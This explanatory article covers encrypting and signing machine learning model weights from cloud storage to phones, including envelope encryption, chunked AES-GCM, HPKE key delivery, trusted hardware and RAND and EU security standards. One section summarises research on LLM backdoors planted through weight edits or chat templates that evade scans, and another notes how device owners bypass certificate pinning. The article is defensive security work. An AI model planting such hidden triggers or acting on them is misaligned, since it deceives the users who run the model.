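# Cryptographic protection of machine learning models, from cloud storage to the user's device

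## What parts of a model need protection, and where can they be read or changed?

A machine learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers it acquired in training, called weights, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A trained model is stored on disk as ordinary files, so anyone who can open them can copy them, and anyone who can write to them can change what the model does. Cryptographic protection uses encryption, digital signatures and secure hardware to prevent copying and detect changes. It matters to companies that rent out or ship models that were expensive to make, and to the people who run a model, because they can't easily tell whether it is the one its maker released.

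### What a deployed model consists of

Weights are useless without an architecture, the arrangement of layers and of the mathematical operations inside each layer. *Loading models*, a page in the documentation of a widely used Hugging Face software library, describes the architecture as the model's "skeleton" and a checkpoint as the set of weights that fits it. An architecture without a checkpoint starts with random weights and produces no meaningful output until someone trains it.

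A language model also needs a tokenizer, which cuts text into the numbered fragments (tokens) that the network takes as input, and configuration files, which record details such as the number and width of the layers. Runtime code reads all of this and does the arithmetic. The parts differ greatly in size. In Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a Meta language model small enough for a phone, the weights take up 2.3 GB, the main tokenizer file 8.7 MB and the configuration file 871 bytes, according to PaddleNLP's *Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct Files*.

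Older weight files in Python's pickle format can execute arbitrary code while a program loads them. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) contrasts them with safetensors, now one of the most popular formats, which holds only a header and raw numbers. The header lists the name, shape and file position of each tensor (a block of weights). A download can still be unsafe when its weights are in safetensors, because the same repository may contain Python files that define the architecture. Setting `trust_remote_code=True` makes the library fetch and run those files, according to *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (jifengwu2k, 2026).

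### Secrecy for the owner, integrity for the user

Owners want to keep their models secret because a model costs far more to train than to run. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief who has the weights avoids the training cost and needs only the architecture and some computing hardware to run the model.

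Hiding the architecture would not help much. RAND judged it harder to secure than the weights because it is small enough for an engineer to remember, many employees need to know it, and the structure of the weights may reveal it. For most language models, little about the architecture is secret anyway. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026), a proposal for confidential cloud inference, treats the operations inside a language model as largely standard and often public, so its design concentrates on hiding the weights. Weights have already leaked, and owners cannot revoke them the way they can change a stolen password. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, and cited press reports on Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

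The user of a model worries instead about whether anyone has tampered with it. The usual fear is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) assumes an attacker who can write to a model's weights before it is distributed, and explicitly does not assume that a public interface gives this access. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) studies backdoors made by changing only a sparse selection of weights after training, in 18 checkpoints with between 124 million and 31.3 billion parameters. The results for one of the models depended on the configuration. The paper also notes that people may deploy a downloaded model without screening its behaviour first.

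An attacker may not need to change the weights. Most chat models come with a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the sequence of tokens the model expects, and GGUF, a popular single-file format, stores the template in the same file as the weights. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to such templates so that a trigger phrase in the user's message would insert hidden instructions ahead of everything else. Across eighteen models, factual accuracy on questions with the trigger fell from 90% to 15% on average, with no measurable change on questions without it. The automated scans on the largest model-sharing site did not flag the altered files. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack through the tokenizer's template alone. A check that covers only the weights would miss all of these changes,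 so integrity checks have to cover the whole package.

Secrecy and integrity are separate protections. Users of a published model still need integrity, even though the model is no longer secret. Integrity checks don't prevent theft either, because a stolen copy is identical to the original and passes any check that the original would pass. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews attacks on phones and other small devices, and classes the theft of weights under intellectual property and the alteration of models under integrity.

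### One model, from training to a phone

A hypothetical company offers a language model about the size of Llama 3.2 1B, both over the internet and inside a phone app. The example is adapted from *Protecting ML models running on edge devices and mobile apps*, a guide by the security engineering company Cossack Labs, except that every phone receives the same model instead of one personal to its user. The company trains the model on rented cloud machines and puts the finished files in a storage bucket, a container in a cloud storage service. Customers' questions go through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests, to a copy of the model on the company's rented servers. The phone app uses the same API to download a copy that runs on the phone.

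Suppose that the company encrypts its network connections and adds no other encryption of its own. Readable copies of the weights, or plaintext in the language of cryptography, then exist in all of these places:

| Stage | Plaintext copies | Who can reach them |
|---|---|---|
| Training workers | Accelerator memory, main memory, checkpoints saved to disk | Engineers with access to the workers, the cloud operator, anyone with stolen credentials |
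| Storage bucket | Current files, older versions, backups | Storage administrators, the cloud operator, anyone with read permission or a working download link |
| Servers behind the API | Local disk, main memory, accelerator memory, memory dumps after a crash | Server administrators, the cloud operator, in some conditions other customers of the same data centre |
| Download | None on the network; one at each end | The sender and the recipient, or an interceptor who defeats the encrypted connection |
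| Phone | App storage, possibly a device backup, memory while the model runs | The phone's owner, malware with privileged access |

Write access does the most damage during training, because every later copy of the model inherits any change. Thieves may find the later stages more attractive. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) argues that weights in training keep changing and stay within a few closely managed clusters, whereas a finished checkpoint stays the same for months and is copied across rented machines.

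Forgotten copies in the bucket are often the dangerous ones. Cossack Labs lists recovering backups and accessing logs among the ways into cloud-stored models. A log seldom contains weights, but it can contain a credential or download link that gives access to the bucket. Encrypting the current file doesn't protect a backup from the week before. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, also warns about insecure backups. It adds that unless the model is trained in protected hardware, an unencrypted copy of the weights exists before they are prepared for protected use, and that the owner should destroy that copy afterwards.

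The servers behind the API hold the most exposed copy of the weights in the cloud. When the service starts, the server reads the weights into main memory and sends them over an internal connection, the PCIe bus, to the accelerators, the graphics processors or similar chips that do most of the arithmetic. The weights stay there as long as the service runs. Jain and colleagues identify three positions from which someone outside the company's software might read them: another machine in the data centre, another customer's accelerator on the same high-speed interconnect, and a probe physically attached to the hardware. Serving software places the weights in large unbroken regions of memory and reads them in a predictable order, so an attacker can work out where each layer begins from the raw bytes alone. The evidence is strongest for the physical probe, since an earlier attack, Hermes, rebuilt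 whole networks without loss from a recording of PCIe traffic. Jain and colleagues claim only that the neighbouring accelerator could potentially view the memory.

Encrypting the download protects the model only from people listening on the network. *DICOMPUTE* (2026), a framework for spreading inference over many machines, notes that transport encryption does not stop an authorised endpoint from seeing the plaintext. When the model is sent to a phone, that endpoint is a device in a stranger's possession. Tsiatsikas and colleagues call theft of the entire model a clear example of a threat that is easier to carry out on a device, because someone with physical or privileged software access can copy the complete file from storage.

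### Three ways to deliver a model, and three attackers

Who the attacker is depends largely on how the model is delivered. The example combines two methods, hosting the model behind an API and shipping it to a consumer's device. An intermediate option is to install it on a customer's own server, which hospitals and banks may prefer because their data then stays on site.

The typical attacker of a hosted model is an outsider who can send questions and read answers. Cossack Labs describes such a model as mainly open to black-box attacks, in which the attacker does not know the model's internals. He cannot copy the weights that way, but he may use the answers to train a surrogate model, an imitation that performs about as well. Owners rarely host models on their own machines, however. Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes a protected service from a company that develops language models,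 lists the infrastructure provider as a separate party that can read anything in the host's memory unless special hardware prevents it. An owner who rents servers therefore relies on the cloud operator's staff and defences, as well as on keeping outsiders out.

When a model runs on a customer's server, the machine's operator could steal it. An administrator needs no exploit to read the disk, save the contents of memory or attach a debugger to the running program, since the job normally allows all of these. An administrator can also replace the program that loads the model. The restraints are mostly legal. Zhu and colleagues observe that many commercial deployments depend on private cloud hosting or legal agreements to control distribution. A contract has some force against a known customer with a reputation to lose, but much less against an intruder who takes over that customer's server.

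A consumer device removes most of that restraint. The attacker may be the device's owner, one of perhaps millions of strangers, who has the hardware and can take as long as he likes. This allows what Cossack Labs calls white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full control over the model and its parameters. Cossack Labs considers these attacks significantly more effective. Many devices also spend long periods offline, so the company cannot rely on a server to authorize each run of the model. Every phone in the example carries the same weights, so the company loses them if a single owner succeeds.

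Integrity is also more complicated on the phone, because two parties may want the model checked. The phone's owner wants to know that nobody altered the model on its way to him. The company may want to know that the owner hasn't altered it himself, for example to remove a restriction. In principle the same signature can serve both purposes, but in the company's case the attacker is the owner, who controls the phone that runs the check and can try to remove it.

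### The cryptographic tools

Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to turn plaintext into unreadable ciphertext and back. The key is short, commonly 128 or 256 bits, and the method is fast enough for files of many gigabytes. The key that encrypts one model is called its data key. Encryption alone hides the content but does not protect it from change. If the standard cipher AES is used in plain counter mode, an attacker who flips one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted weights, and the recipient gets no warning. Authenticated encryption detects such changes. AES-GCM, the most common form, produces a short tag from the key and the ciphertext, and decryption fails if the tag does not match. It also needs a number, called a nonce or initialization vector, that must never repeat under the same key, because a repeat can expose information about the plaintext and let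 an attacker forge tags. The tag has a limit that matters for phones, which is that anyone who holds the data key can alter the model, encrypt it again and produce a valid tag.

Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys. Anyone may know the public key and encrypt with it, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt. Public-key encryption is slow and poorly suited to large files, so systems combine it with symmetric encryption. They encrypt the model once with a data key, then encrypt only that key for each recipient. Hybrid Public Key Encryption (HPKE), an internet standard, defines ways to do this, and Cossack Labs suggests it for sending a data key to a phone. A key used only to encrypt data keys is called a wrapping key, and it can be symmetric or part of a public-key pair.

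A digest is the short output of a cryptographic hash function. SHA-256, for example, reduces a file of any size to 32 bytes, and in practice changing one bit in the file changes the digest. Nobody knows a feasible way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 digest. Computing a digest requires no secret, though, so an attacker who can replace a model on a download page can usually replace the digest printed next to it.

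Signatures let the recipient detect that substitution. The maker uses a private key to compute a signature over the digest, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't use that key to make a new one. A signed list of files and their digests, called a manifest, can cover the tokenizer, chat template and code as well as the weights. Signing doesn't keep the files secret. Signatures on old versions also stay valid, so an attacker can attempt a rollback by replacing the current release with an earlier one that the maker signed. The check also depends on the recipient having the correct public key.

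A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor whose memory the machine's ordinary operating system cannot read. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the hardware also disables debugging features inside the TEE so that nobody can watch or alter the program as it runs. On servers, a TEE can enclose an entire virtual machine, as Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP do. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that a language model needs protection on the graphics processor as well as the main processor, because its weights pass through the memory of both.

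Attestation lets a remote party check what software is running in a TEE. The hardware computes digests of the software it has loaded, signs them with a key rooted in the chip, and sends the result to the party that requested it. A key broker can then compare the digests with an approved list and release the data key only if they match. This comparison identifies the program but does not detect flaws in it, so an approved program with a flaw that leaks weights will still pass. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want the parties to audit the program's source code and confirm that the running version was built from it.

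### Why encryption alone is not enough

A layer of a neural network typically multiplies a list of numbers *x* by a table of weights *W* and adds a list of weights *b*, giving *Wx* + *b*. An ordinary processor needs the actual values of *W* and *b* to do this. AES is designed to destroy every arithmetical relation between the plaintext and the ciphertext, so multiplying by encrypted weights gives noise, and the software must decrypt them first. OpenMLSys' *Security Protection of Models*, a chapter of an open textbook, distinguishes static protection, which covers storage and transfer, from dynamic protection, which covers the running model. File encryption is static protection, and it leaves the model in memory as plaintext throughout inference.

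Some forms of encryption permit arithmetic on ciphertext. The best known is homomorphic encryption, but the obstacle is the amount of computation it requires. Zhu and colleagues cite work in which a fully encrypted model of about 100 million parameters needed several minutes for one forward pass (one run of the input through all the layers). The model in the example is roughly twelve times larger and makes at least one such pass for each token it generates. Pattern Labs and Anthropic concluded in 2025 that the technique was not yet mature enough for AI inference at the scale and speed required, and treated full decryption as necessary.

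A trusted execution environment (TEE) holds the model in plaintext and restricts who can read it. Even on servers, this protection is limited. According to Jain and colleagues, NVIDIA's confidential computing mode encrypts traffic between the main processor and the accelerator and blocks unauthorised software from the accelerator's memory, but the weights in that memory remain in plaintext, and an attacker who probes the chip or bypasses its firmware could still recover them. On the phone, the company can encrypt the bucket and the download correctly and still leave 2.3 GB of readable weights in the memory of a device someone else owns.

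## How are weights encrypted in cloud storage, and who holds the keys?

Once the company encrypts the files in its bucket, it only has to keep a key secret. A 32-byte key is much easier to guard than gigabytes of weights, but the company can't keep it offline, because the servers that run the model need it every time they start. The usual solution in the cloud is envelope encryption, in which a second key encrypts the first.

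### Envelope encryption

The wrapping key, used to encrypt the model's data key, stays in a key-management service, which stores keys and carries out operations with them on request. Behind such a service there is usually a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without releasing them. Storing a model takes four steps:

1. The company's software asks the key service for a new data key. The service generates 32 random bytes and returns them in two forms, one readable and one encrypted under the wrapping key.
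2. The software encrypts the model with the readable data key.
3. It uploads the encrypted model to the bucket and puts the encrypted data key beside it.
4. It erases the readable data key from memory.

A server that needs the model downloads the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key, then sends only the encrypted data key to the key service. The service checks the server's identity against the access rules for the wrapping key, which encrypts the data key, and logs the request. If the rules allow it, the hardware security module (HSM) decrypts ("unwraps") the data key, and the service returns it over an encrypted connection. The server then uses the data key to decrypt the weights. The weights never pass through the key service, because HSMs handle short messages and would be very slow with whole models.

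The encrypted data key can be stored next to the model because it is useless without the wrapping key. An attacker needs both permission to read the bucket and permission to unwrap the key. The company can give these permissions to different people, since the administrators who maintain storage backups and those who manage keys don't need each other's access. This separation fails if a single administrator's account can grant itself both permissions.

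### Encryption by the provider or before upload

The large storage providers encrypt all files by default with keys that they manage themselves, and they decrypt a file automatically for anyone who has permission to read it. The encryption protects the weights if someone steals a disk from the data centre or the provider discards one without wiping it. It doesn't protect them from a thief who logs in with a stolen password.

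The company can instead have the provider encrypt the weights with a wrapping key that the company controls. Anyone who reads the weights then needs permission to use the key as well as permission to read the file, and the company can block all access by disabling the key. This also limits the damage if someone makes the bucket public by mistake, because strangers don't have permission to use the key. The provider's machines still handle unencrypted weights during each upload and download.

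If the company encrypts the model before uploading it, the storage service receives only ciphertext. How well this protects the model from the provider depends on where the company keeps the wrapping key. If the key is in the same provider's key service, the company still relies on that provider's HSMs and internal controls. The company can avoid this by keeping the key in its own HSM or with another provider, but it is then responsible for safeguarding the key, and if it loses the key, it can't decrypt the stored model.

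| Attacker | Provider encrypts with its own key | Provider encrypts, company controls the wrapping key | Company encrypts before upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with a disk from the data centre | Gets ciphertext | Gets ciphertext | Gets ciphertext |
| Stranger who finds the bucket open to the public | Gets the weights | Gets nothing | Gets ciphertext |
| Holder of a download link made by an authorised account | Gets the weights | Gets the weights if that account may use the key | Gets ciphertext |
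| Insider at the storage provider | Depends on the provider's controls | Depends on the provider's controls | Gets ciphertext if the key is elsewhere |
| Thief with an account that may read the bucket and unwrap the key | Gets the weights | Gets the weights | Gets the weights |

Encrypting the weights before upload protects them best in storage, but it helps the company in the example less than the table suggests, because its rented machines still need readable weights in memory. Keeping the key elsewhere stops the provider's storage staff from reading the weights, but it may not stop the people who run its servers.

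### Cutting a large model into chunks

AES-GCM can encrypt the 2.3 GB phone model in one operation. Suppose that the company also hosts a larger model with 70 billion weights, each stored in 2 bytes:

70,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 140,000,000,000 bytes = 140 GB

Model weights larger than about 68.7 GB are too big to encrypt with AES-GCM under one key and nonce. AES-GCM divides the plaintext into 16-byte blocks and XORs each block with a mask, which it computes from the key, the nonce and a 32-bit counter. NIST SP 800-38D, the US standard for this mode, allows at most 2³² − 2 blocks per nonce, which is 32 bytes short of 64 GiB. Beyond that limit, the counter would repeat values it had already used, and two parts of the model would have the same mask. An attacker could then XOR the two pieces of ciphertext, which cancels the mask and leaves the XOR of the two sets of weights.

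Since 140 GB is slightly more than twice the limit, the company needs to split the model into at least three pieces, though much smaller pieces are more practical. Software can check a piece's tag only after processing the whole piece, so a server would have to hold all of a 50 GB piece before it could safely use any of it. Chunks of 64 MiB avoid this, and the 16-byte tags for all 2,087 chunks add only about 33 KB. The server can decrypt several chunks at once while others are still arriving, and if one is damaged, it downloads only that chunk again.

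However, each tag covers only its own chunk. Suppose that every chunk carries a random nonce and its tag, and nothing records how the chunks fit together. An attacker who can write to the bucket, but has no key, can still do damage in several ways:

- He can swap chunk 12 with chunk 900. Both tags remain valid, and because almost any string of bits can be read as a list of numbers, the model may still load, with two blocks of about 33.5 million weights in the wrong places.
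- He can delete the last 500 chunks. A program that simply reads to the end accepts the shorter file.
- If the company used the same data key for an earlier version, he can mix old chunks with new ones, perhaps to undo part of a safety fix.

AES-GCM can prevent all of this because it accepts additional authenticated data, which the tag covers but the cipher does not encrypt. When encrypting each chunk, the company supplies the model's name, its version, the chunk's position and the total number of chunks, for instance "version 3, chunk 12 of 2,087". The server supplies the same details when it decrypts chunk 12. If an attacker has put chunk 900 in its place, the tag does not match and decryption fails. Changing the total to hide missing chunks makes every tag fail, and a chunk from version 2 fails because the server supplies "version 3".

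The server must get the current version number from a source the attacker can't change. Otherwise, the attacker can replace everything with older copies at once, including the encrypted data key and the version label. A digital signature is also needed to show who made the file, because the authentication tags don't.

If the chunk number is used as the nonce, no two chunks of one version share a nonce, but each version still needs a new data key. With the same key, chunk 12 of version 2 and chunk 12 of version 3 would have identical masks, and anyone who had a readable copy of one version could decrypt the other. A new data key is only 32 random bytes, so there is little reason to reuse an old one.

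### How long encryption takes

Encryption adds little to a model's loading time. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, put the limit for AES-256-GCM at about 13.9 GB/s on one core of their Intel server processor, which has special instructions for AES. At that speed, one core decrypts the 140 GB model in about ten seconds. Downloading the model over a 10-gigabit connection takes at least 112 seconds, and the server can decrypt chunks during the download. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in low overheads, but anyone with a similar processor can check the cipher's speed using OpenSSL's built-in test.

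Very small chunks would waste some of this speed. Asad and Grunseid also measured encrypted transfers between main memory and a graphics processor, where each small transfer took a fixed 3 to 6 microseconds to set up. Transfers of 4 KB reached only 0.13 GB/s, against 9.64 GB/s for transfers of 64 MB. At those rates, moving 140 GB would take about 18 minutes in 4 KB transfers and 15 seconds in 64 MB transfers. The figures do not apply directly to stored files, because these transfers involve more than the cipher, but a fixed setup time per chunk is a good reason to choose chunks of megabytes.

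### Changing the keys

Companies replace wrapping keys on a schedule, and sooner if they suspect a leak. With envelope encryption, a routine replacement leaves the 140 GB encrypted model unchanged. The key service decrypts the data key with the old wrapping key and encrypts it with the new one, and the company overwrites the encrypted data key in the bucket. If the service uses AES-GCM, the company rewrites 60 bytes (a 12-byte nonce, the 32-byte encrypted key and a 16-byte tag), plus any labels the service adds. If the wrapping key had encrypted the model directly, the company would have to decrypt and re-encrypt all 140 GB, as well as every other version and backup under that key.

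Some cloud services offer automatic rotation of wrapping keys. The service uses the new wrapping key for new data keys and keeps the old one to unwrap existing data keys. A company that wants to retire the old key completely has to rewrap the existing data keys itself.

If a wrapping key leaks, the company must re-encrypt the entire model with a new data key. Rewrapping the old data key is not enough, because the attacker may have already copied the encrypted data key and can unwrap that copy with the leaked wrapping key. Re-encryption can't protect the weights if the attacker already has both the old ciphertext and the old data key.

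Wrapping the data key also makes deletion easier. When the company destroys the only wrapping key for an old version, every encrypted copy of that version becomes unreadable, including forgotten backups, unless someone kept the unwrapped data key. Plaintext copies remain readable.

### What encryption at rest does not stop

Stolen credentials defeat encryption at rest if they carry permission to decrypt, because the key service can't distinguish the thief from the account's owner. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain*, a law firm's summary of RAND's 2024 report on securing weights, lists the compromise of existing credentials among nine categories of attack. The company can reduce the danger with narrow access rules, for example by letting only its serving machines unwrap the key and giving them credentials that expire within hours. It can also monitor the log of key requests. A server normally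 unwraps the key once, when it starts, so a request from an unfamiliar machine in the middle of the night should raise an alarm. The alarm may come too late, though, because the thief needs to obtain the key only once.

Insiders with permission to decrypt are harder to guard against, because some engineers need the weights for their work. The company can require a second person to approve each release of the key, or have engineers run their jobs on machines that hold the weights, so that they never download a copy. Some newer systems give the key to an approved machine instead of a person. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes one in which a key broker releases the key only after the machine passes attestation.

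Plaintext copies outside the bucket are also easy to create by accident. A training run saves checkpoints so that it can restart after a failure, and these are often much larger than the final model. In a common setup, each weight takes 14 bytes during training: 2 for the working value, 4 for a more precise copy and 8 for two running averages that the training algorithm keeps. For 70 billion weights, that makes 980 GB per checkpoint, and engineers may write many checkpoints to fast temporary disks with weaker access rules than the bucket. Serving software may also keep a decrypted copy on a local disk so that it can restart quickly. An engineer who compresses the model to 4 bits per weight creates a new 35 GB file, which may work nearly as well as the original and is easier to steal. A nightly backup of any of these disks creates another copy.

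Encrypting those disks protects the weights only partly, because a running machine decrypts its disks for any program with permission to read them. The company also needs a list of where the weights are stored and a rule that software decrypts them only in memory.

### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report introduced a scale for judging all of these protections together. It identified 38 attack vectors and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers a developer should be able to resist. Irregular's summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, describes attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced state operations. Irregular was formerly called Pattern Labs, and its chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the top level as one at which a developer could plausibly thwart top-priority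 operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions.

The 2024 report gave only preliminary benchmarks for each level. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) proposes a much more detailed standard for the middle of the scale, where the attackers are organised cybercriminals and insiders. It has 262 controls aimed at 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND adapted the controls from NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, and designed them so that a developer could introduce them step by step within six to twelve months.

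That catalogue's control for stored data is SC-28, reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-28*. One part requires encryption to prevent unauthorised disclosure and modification, and lets the organisation specify which data and systems it covers. NIST includes this part in its baselines for moderate- and high-impact systems. Another part requires protected storage for the keys, with a hardware-protected key store as one option. RAND adapted the catalogue for SL3, so a developer can't assume that meeting the general wording of SC-28 is enough for that level.

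A separate RAND guide, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, gives more direct advice. It recommends encrypting weights at rest and in transit, using hardware-based encryption for stored weights, and restricting access by role. It also recommends keeping weights on secure servers and off local devices, which the company in the example can't do for a model that has to run on phones.

RAND's recommendations are not law, but a government contract can make the catalogue underlying them, NIST's SP 800-53, binding. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that US federal procurement rules already require contractors to implement SP 800-53, and suggests that a new NIST draft on AI data centres, SP 800-239, could enter contracts in the same way. The draft is voluntary for private companies, and NIST accepted comments on it until 25 September 2026.

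### The European Union's Code of Practice

The European Union ties technical measures more closely to law. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to protect those models with adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a Code of Practice published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. The Code is voluntary, and according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers may show compliance by other appropriate methods. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the *Overview* gave 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

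The chapter applies to few companies. The experts who led its drafting assumed that it would cover between 5 and 15 providers, although they warned that the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations might soon cover many more models. Signatories also don't have to apply the security measures to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The phone model in the example would be exempt.

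For models it does cover, the chapter requires protection against insiders and against outside attackers without state backing. It describes the latter as comparable to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation and have no access to the target beforehand. These are roughly the attackers that SL3 is meant to stop. The measures for weights apply until the developer releases them publicly or securely deletes them, and several deal directly with the stray copies described above:

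- Developers keep a secure register of every device and location that stores the weights.
- They control access to those devices, with an alert if someone copies weights to a device the developer doesn't manage.
- They encrypt the weights in transport and storage with at least 256-bit security, and store the keys on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip attached to or built into a computer.
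- They decrypt weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that does not persist.
- They use attested trusted execution environments, "as appropriate", while the model runs.

The encryption measure calls for weights to be "always encrypted during transportation and storage as appropriate", and the words "as appropriate" allow exceptions. A signatory may also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. This option matters for envelope encryption in the cloud, where the wrapping key is normally in an HSM rather than a TPM. An HSM seems at least as good for the purpose, but the developer would have to argue this.

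The 256-bit requirement is more demanding because it applies to the wrapping key as well as the data key. AES-256 meets it for both, but a developer who encrypts the model with AES-256 and wraps the data key with a 2,048-bit RSA key falls short, because NIST rates RSA keys of that size at only about 112 bits of security.

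## How can a model be sent so that only the intended device can open it?

A server in the company's cloud account gets the data key by identifying itself to the key service. A customer's phone is outside that account, so the company has to send it the encrypted model and find a safe way to send the key. TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web connections, protects the model only while it is on the network.

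### What TLS protects during a download

When a TLS connection opens, the phone and the server agree on temporary keys, and the server proves its identity with a certificate. A certificate authority, an organisation the phone already trusts, has signed the certificate to confirm which public key belongs to the company's domain name. The phone and server then use authenticated encryption for everything they send. Someone on the same Wi-Fi network can see which server the phone contacts and roughly how much it downloads, but can't read the model, and the connection fails if they change the data.

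TLS protection ends at the machine that holds the certificate's private key, which often isn't the machine that stores the model. Companies with many users normally send large files through a content-delivery network (CDN), which keeps copies on servers near the users. The phone's connection ends at the CDN, which fetches the file from the bucket over a separate connection. A load balancer may decrypt requests to the API and distribute them among the company's servers, sometimes without encrypting them again. Whoever controls these machines can read a model protected only by TLS. In *Cryptographic protection of ML models*, Cossack Labs engineer Anastasiia Voitova (vixentael) lists five kinds of attack and says TLS stops only one, interception on the network. TLS doesn't protect against physical access to servers, privileged access to databases or systems, or stolen backups and logs.

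TLS encryption also ends on the phone, and the phone's owner may want to see what arrives there. The owner can run a proxy, a program that relays traffic between phone and server, and set the phone to trust a certificate authority he has created. The proxy presents its own certificate for the company's domain to the phone, decrypts the traffic, and passes it on over a second connection. By default, recent Android apps ignore authorities added by the user, but an owner with full control of the operating system can add his own to the system's list of trusted authorities.

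Certificate pinning blocks the proxy. The app carries a digest of the public key it expects and closes the connection if the server presents any other key, even one with a valid certificate. Pinning also protects honest users if an attacker deceives a certificate authority or breaks into it. But the phone's owner can remove the check, because it is code on his own device. He can edit the app so that the comparison always succeeds, or use a tool such as Frida to make the same change while the app is running. Cossack Labs describes both methods as ways around an app's anti-debugging checks, and they work on pinning too. Pinning also doesn't keep the model from the CDN, because the pinned key is the one the CDN's server uses.

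### Cossack Labs' delivery scheme

If the company encrypts the model before uploading it, the CDN holds only ciphertext, and what remains is to get a 32-byte data key to the right phone. Cossack Labs worked on this for a popular app whose makers wanted to move their models from busy servers onto users' phones. Cossack Labs' *Cryptographic IP protection for AI/ML product* dates the project to between December 2020 and June 2021. Applied to the company in the example, the scheme in the firm's guide works like this:

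1. The company encrypts each model with its own data key, puts the ciphertext in the bucket and keeps the data key in a key vault.
2. Before a download, the app generates a temporary key pair for this one delivery. The private key stays on the phone.
3. The app sends a request through the API with the public key, the user's login token and some details of the device for the audit log.
4. The company's server (the backend) checks the token, encrypts the data key to the app's public key with HPKE or the older ECIES, and returns the result with a presigned link. Such a link lets whoever holds it download one file until it expires, which Cossack Labs suggests should be after about five minutes.
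5. The app downloads the encrypted model, recovers the data key with its private key, and destroys the key pair.
6. The app decrypts the model with the data key.
7. The app encrypts the model again under a new random key, which it keeps in the phone's key storage, and from then on decrypts the model only before use.

The model arrives already encrypted, but according to vixentael, the last step is meant to make the stored copy depend only on keys from the device, not on the server's keys. If every phone receives the same file and the app keeps the company's data key, malware can steal the model by sending out just that 32-byte key, because the thief can download the ciphertext himself. Once the app has erased the key, the malware has to send out 2.3 GB.

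vixentael reports that the cryptography adds no delay users would notice, and argues that a phone fast enough to run a model at 50 to 60 frames per second can also decrypt one quickly. The talk gives no timings, but this is plausible because AES is fast on modern processors.

### How HPKE wraps the data key

Barnes, Bhargavan and colleagues, in *Hybrid Public Key Encryption*, the specification known as RFC 9180, define HPKE as a combination of three components. A company can choose the algorithm for each. With a common choice for the key exchange, the elliptic curve X25519, they work as follows:

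1. **Key encapsulation.** The phone's private key is a large number *a*. Its public key is *aG*, the result of adding a fixed point *G* on the curve to itself *a* times. The backend picks a temporary number *b*, computes *b*(*aG*) and sends the phone *bG*. The phone computes *a*(*bG*), which is the same point. An eavesdropper sees *aG* and *bG*, but nobody knows a practical way to get *abG* from them on an ordinary computer.
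2. **Key derivation.** Both sides put the common point and the two public keys through a function based on a cryptographic hash, which gives a shared secret. They combine the secret with an optional text field, `info`, to produce an encryption key and a nonce.
3. **Authenticated encryption.** The backend encrypts the data key with, for example, AES-256-GCM, and the phone decrypts it.

The 80-byte response consists of the point *bG* (32 bytes), the encrypted data key (32 bytes) and the tag (16 bytes). The company can put the model's name, its version and the user's account number in `info`. If the phone supplies different details, it derives a different key and decryption fails, so a response made for one model, version or account can't be used for another. The specification recommends at most 64 bytes for `info`, which is enough for short identifiers.

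HPKE has no forward secrecy for the recipient, so anyone who obtains the phone's private key can open every message encrypted to it. The Cossack Labs scheme limits this risk by using a temporary key pair. Once the app has destroyed the pair, a thief who takes the phone can't open a previously recorded response. Resending an old response to the phone also fails, because the phone has a new pair by then. As an alternative, vixentael mentions keeping a permanent public key for each device in the user database, which lets the backend recognise the device but gives up the advantage of temporary keys.

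With HPKE in its basic mode, the phone can't verify who sent the message, since anyone can encrypt to a public key. The Cossack Labs design has to use TLS for that, preferably with pinning. ECIES uses the same kind of key exchange, but it exists in several incompatible versions. Barnes and colleagues criticize the existing standards for using outdated components, lacking a proof of strong security, or lacking test data for checking an implementation.

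### What an attacker gets

An attacker who steals a download link gets only ciphertext, which is useless unless the data key leaks. vixentael still recommends keeping links out of logs, not backing up the files and deleting them every hour. Hourly deletion works for files made for one user, but not for a file that everyone downloads. Short expiry times can also inconvenience honest users. If a link expires after five minutes, downloading 2.3 GB in that time takes a steady 61 megabits per second. Storage services usually check the expiry only when a request begins, so a slow download can finish, but an app that loses its connection after the link expires needs a new one.

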